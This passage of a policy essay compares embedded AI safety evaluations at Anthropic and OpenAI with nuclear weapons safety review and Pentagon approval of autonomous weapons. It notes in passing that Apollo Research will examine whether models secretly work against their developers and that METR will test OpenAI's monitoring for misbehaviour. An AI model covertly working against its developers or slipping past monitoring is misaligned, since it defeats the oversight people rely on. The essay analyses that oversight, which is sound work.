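Anthropic's other evaluators have less independence. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, needs permission to publish its results. Accenture, a consulting firm, is paid by Anthropic for its work and has a joint business group with the company. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties. Accenture could lose business if its findings displease Anthropic, though this doesn't prove that it will be lenient.

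OpenAI took a month longer and offered less. It announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and will test the company's monitoring.
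- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks. Apollo can question only employees OpenAI approved, although it can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with anyone else who contacts them.

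Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI responded to her criticism by saying that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Apollo is also limited in what it can publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, explains that Apollo can report something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

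Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. He is right, judging by the terms published so far. An employee can usually talk to colleagues without prior approval, and Anthropic has shown that a competitor can offer METR broader access.

None of the published arrangements gives evaluators the power to stop a release or withdraw a model. Anthropic compares its program to bank supervision, in which inspectors from a government agency work inside large banks. But that agency can order a bank to change its behavior, while METR can only publish its findings. The Drell panel had no power to give orders either, yet the Navy changed how it loaded Trident missiles soon after the panel's report. A published report can lead to change when it is specific and the change is easy to make.

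### Approving autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has its own rules for AI in weapons. Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon must pass a second review before the military can field it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

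Some weapons do not need this review, including certain systems that defend a base or ship under human supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it for urgent military need.

Each of these senior officials can therefore block a weapon, which is more than the nuclear safety groups could do. But all of them work for the organization that wants to use it. No civilian agency has the role in autonomous weapons that the Energy Department has in nuclear weapons, and the engineers who build and test autonomous weapons have no vote.

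The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads an independent office that judges whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. A major program normally cannot enter full production until the director has reported to Congress. The director cannot reject a weapon, but an unfavorable report gives Congress a reason to ask questions.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The director kept the same legal authority but had fewer people to find problems. Hegseth described some of the office's work as redundant, and some of it may have been, since the services have their own testers. But those testers belong to the service that wants the weapon, as did most members of the nuclear safety groups.

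### How far the comparison holds

Critics quoted by CNBC compare self-regulation by AI companies to letting big banks guard against a financial crisis or drug companies sell products without approval. The comparison with Sandia is an inference from the two records, and it is inexact.

Software is much easier to change than a bomb. An AI company does not need a place at Pantex or a kit for every aircraft, so the objections about factory space and production mostly do not apply. But taking the old bombs off alert did not need a factory either, and it still took sixteen years. Even an easy remedy helps only if the person in charge will accept some loss of capability.

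Some AI systems are also difficult to withdraw. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the company loses control of them and anyone with a copy can keep using them. The decision to release such a model therefore matters almost as much as Sandia's signature did.

When an AI developer also runs the system, no dispute between agencies can delay a correction. Such disputes are the explanation that fits the most cases in the nuclear program. The same executives fill the roles that were divided among Sandia, the Energy Department and SAC, so the closest parallel is February 1974, when Sandia's own managers rejected the retrofit.

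Commercial competition may put more pressure on those executives than the military put on Sandia. A developer that delays a model can lose customers and investors, whereas Sandia did not lose sales when a retrofit was delayed. OpenAI's directors have some protection from this pressure. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's change of corporate structure, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require directors to consider only the company's mission in safety decisions, not shareholders' financial interests. However, the rule covers directors, and executives make most of the decisions first.

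AI companies also release products far more often. A new bomb took years to develop, while OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. Safety staff therefore have many more chances to object before a release, and each delay can be short, but they have less time to prepare their evidence. Peurifoy had months to prepare his case for the retrofit. An AI model could be released and replaced in that time.
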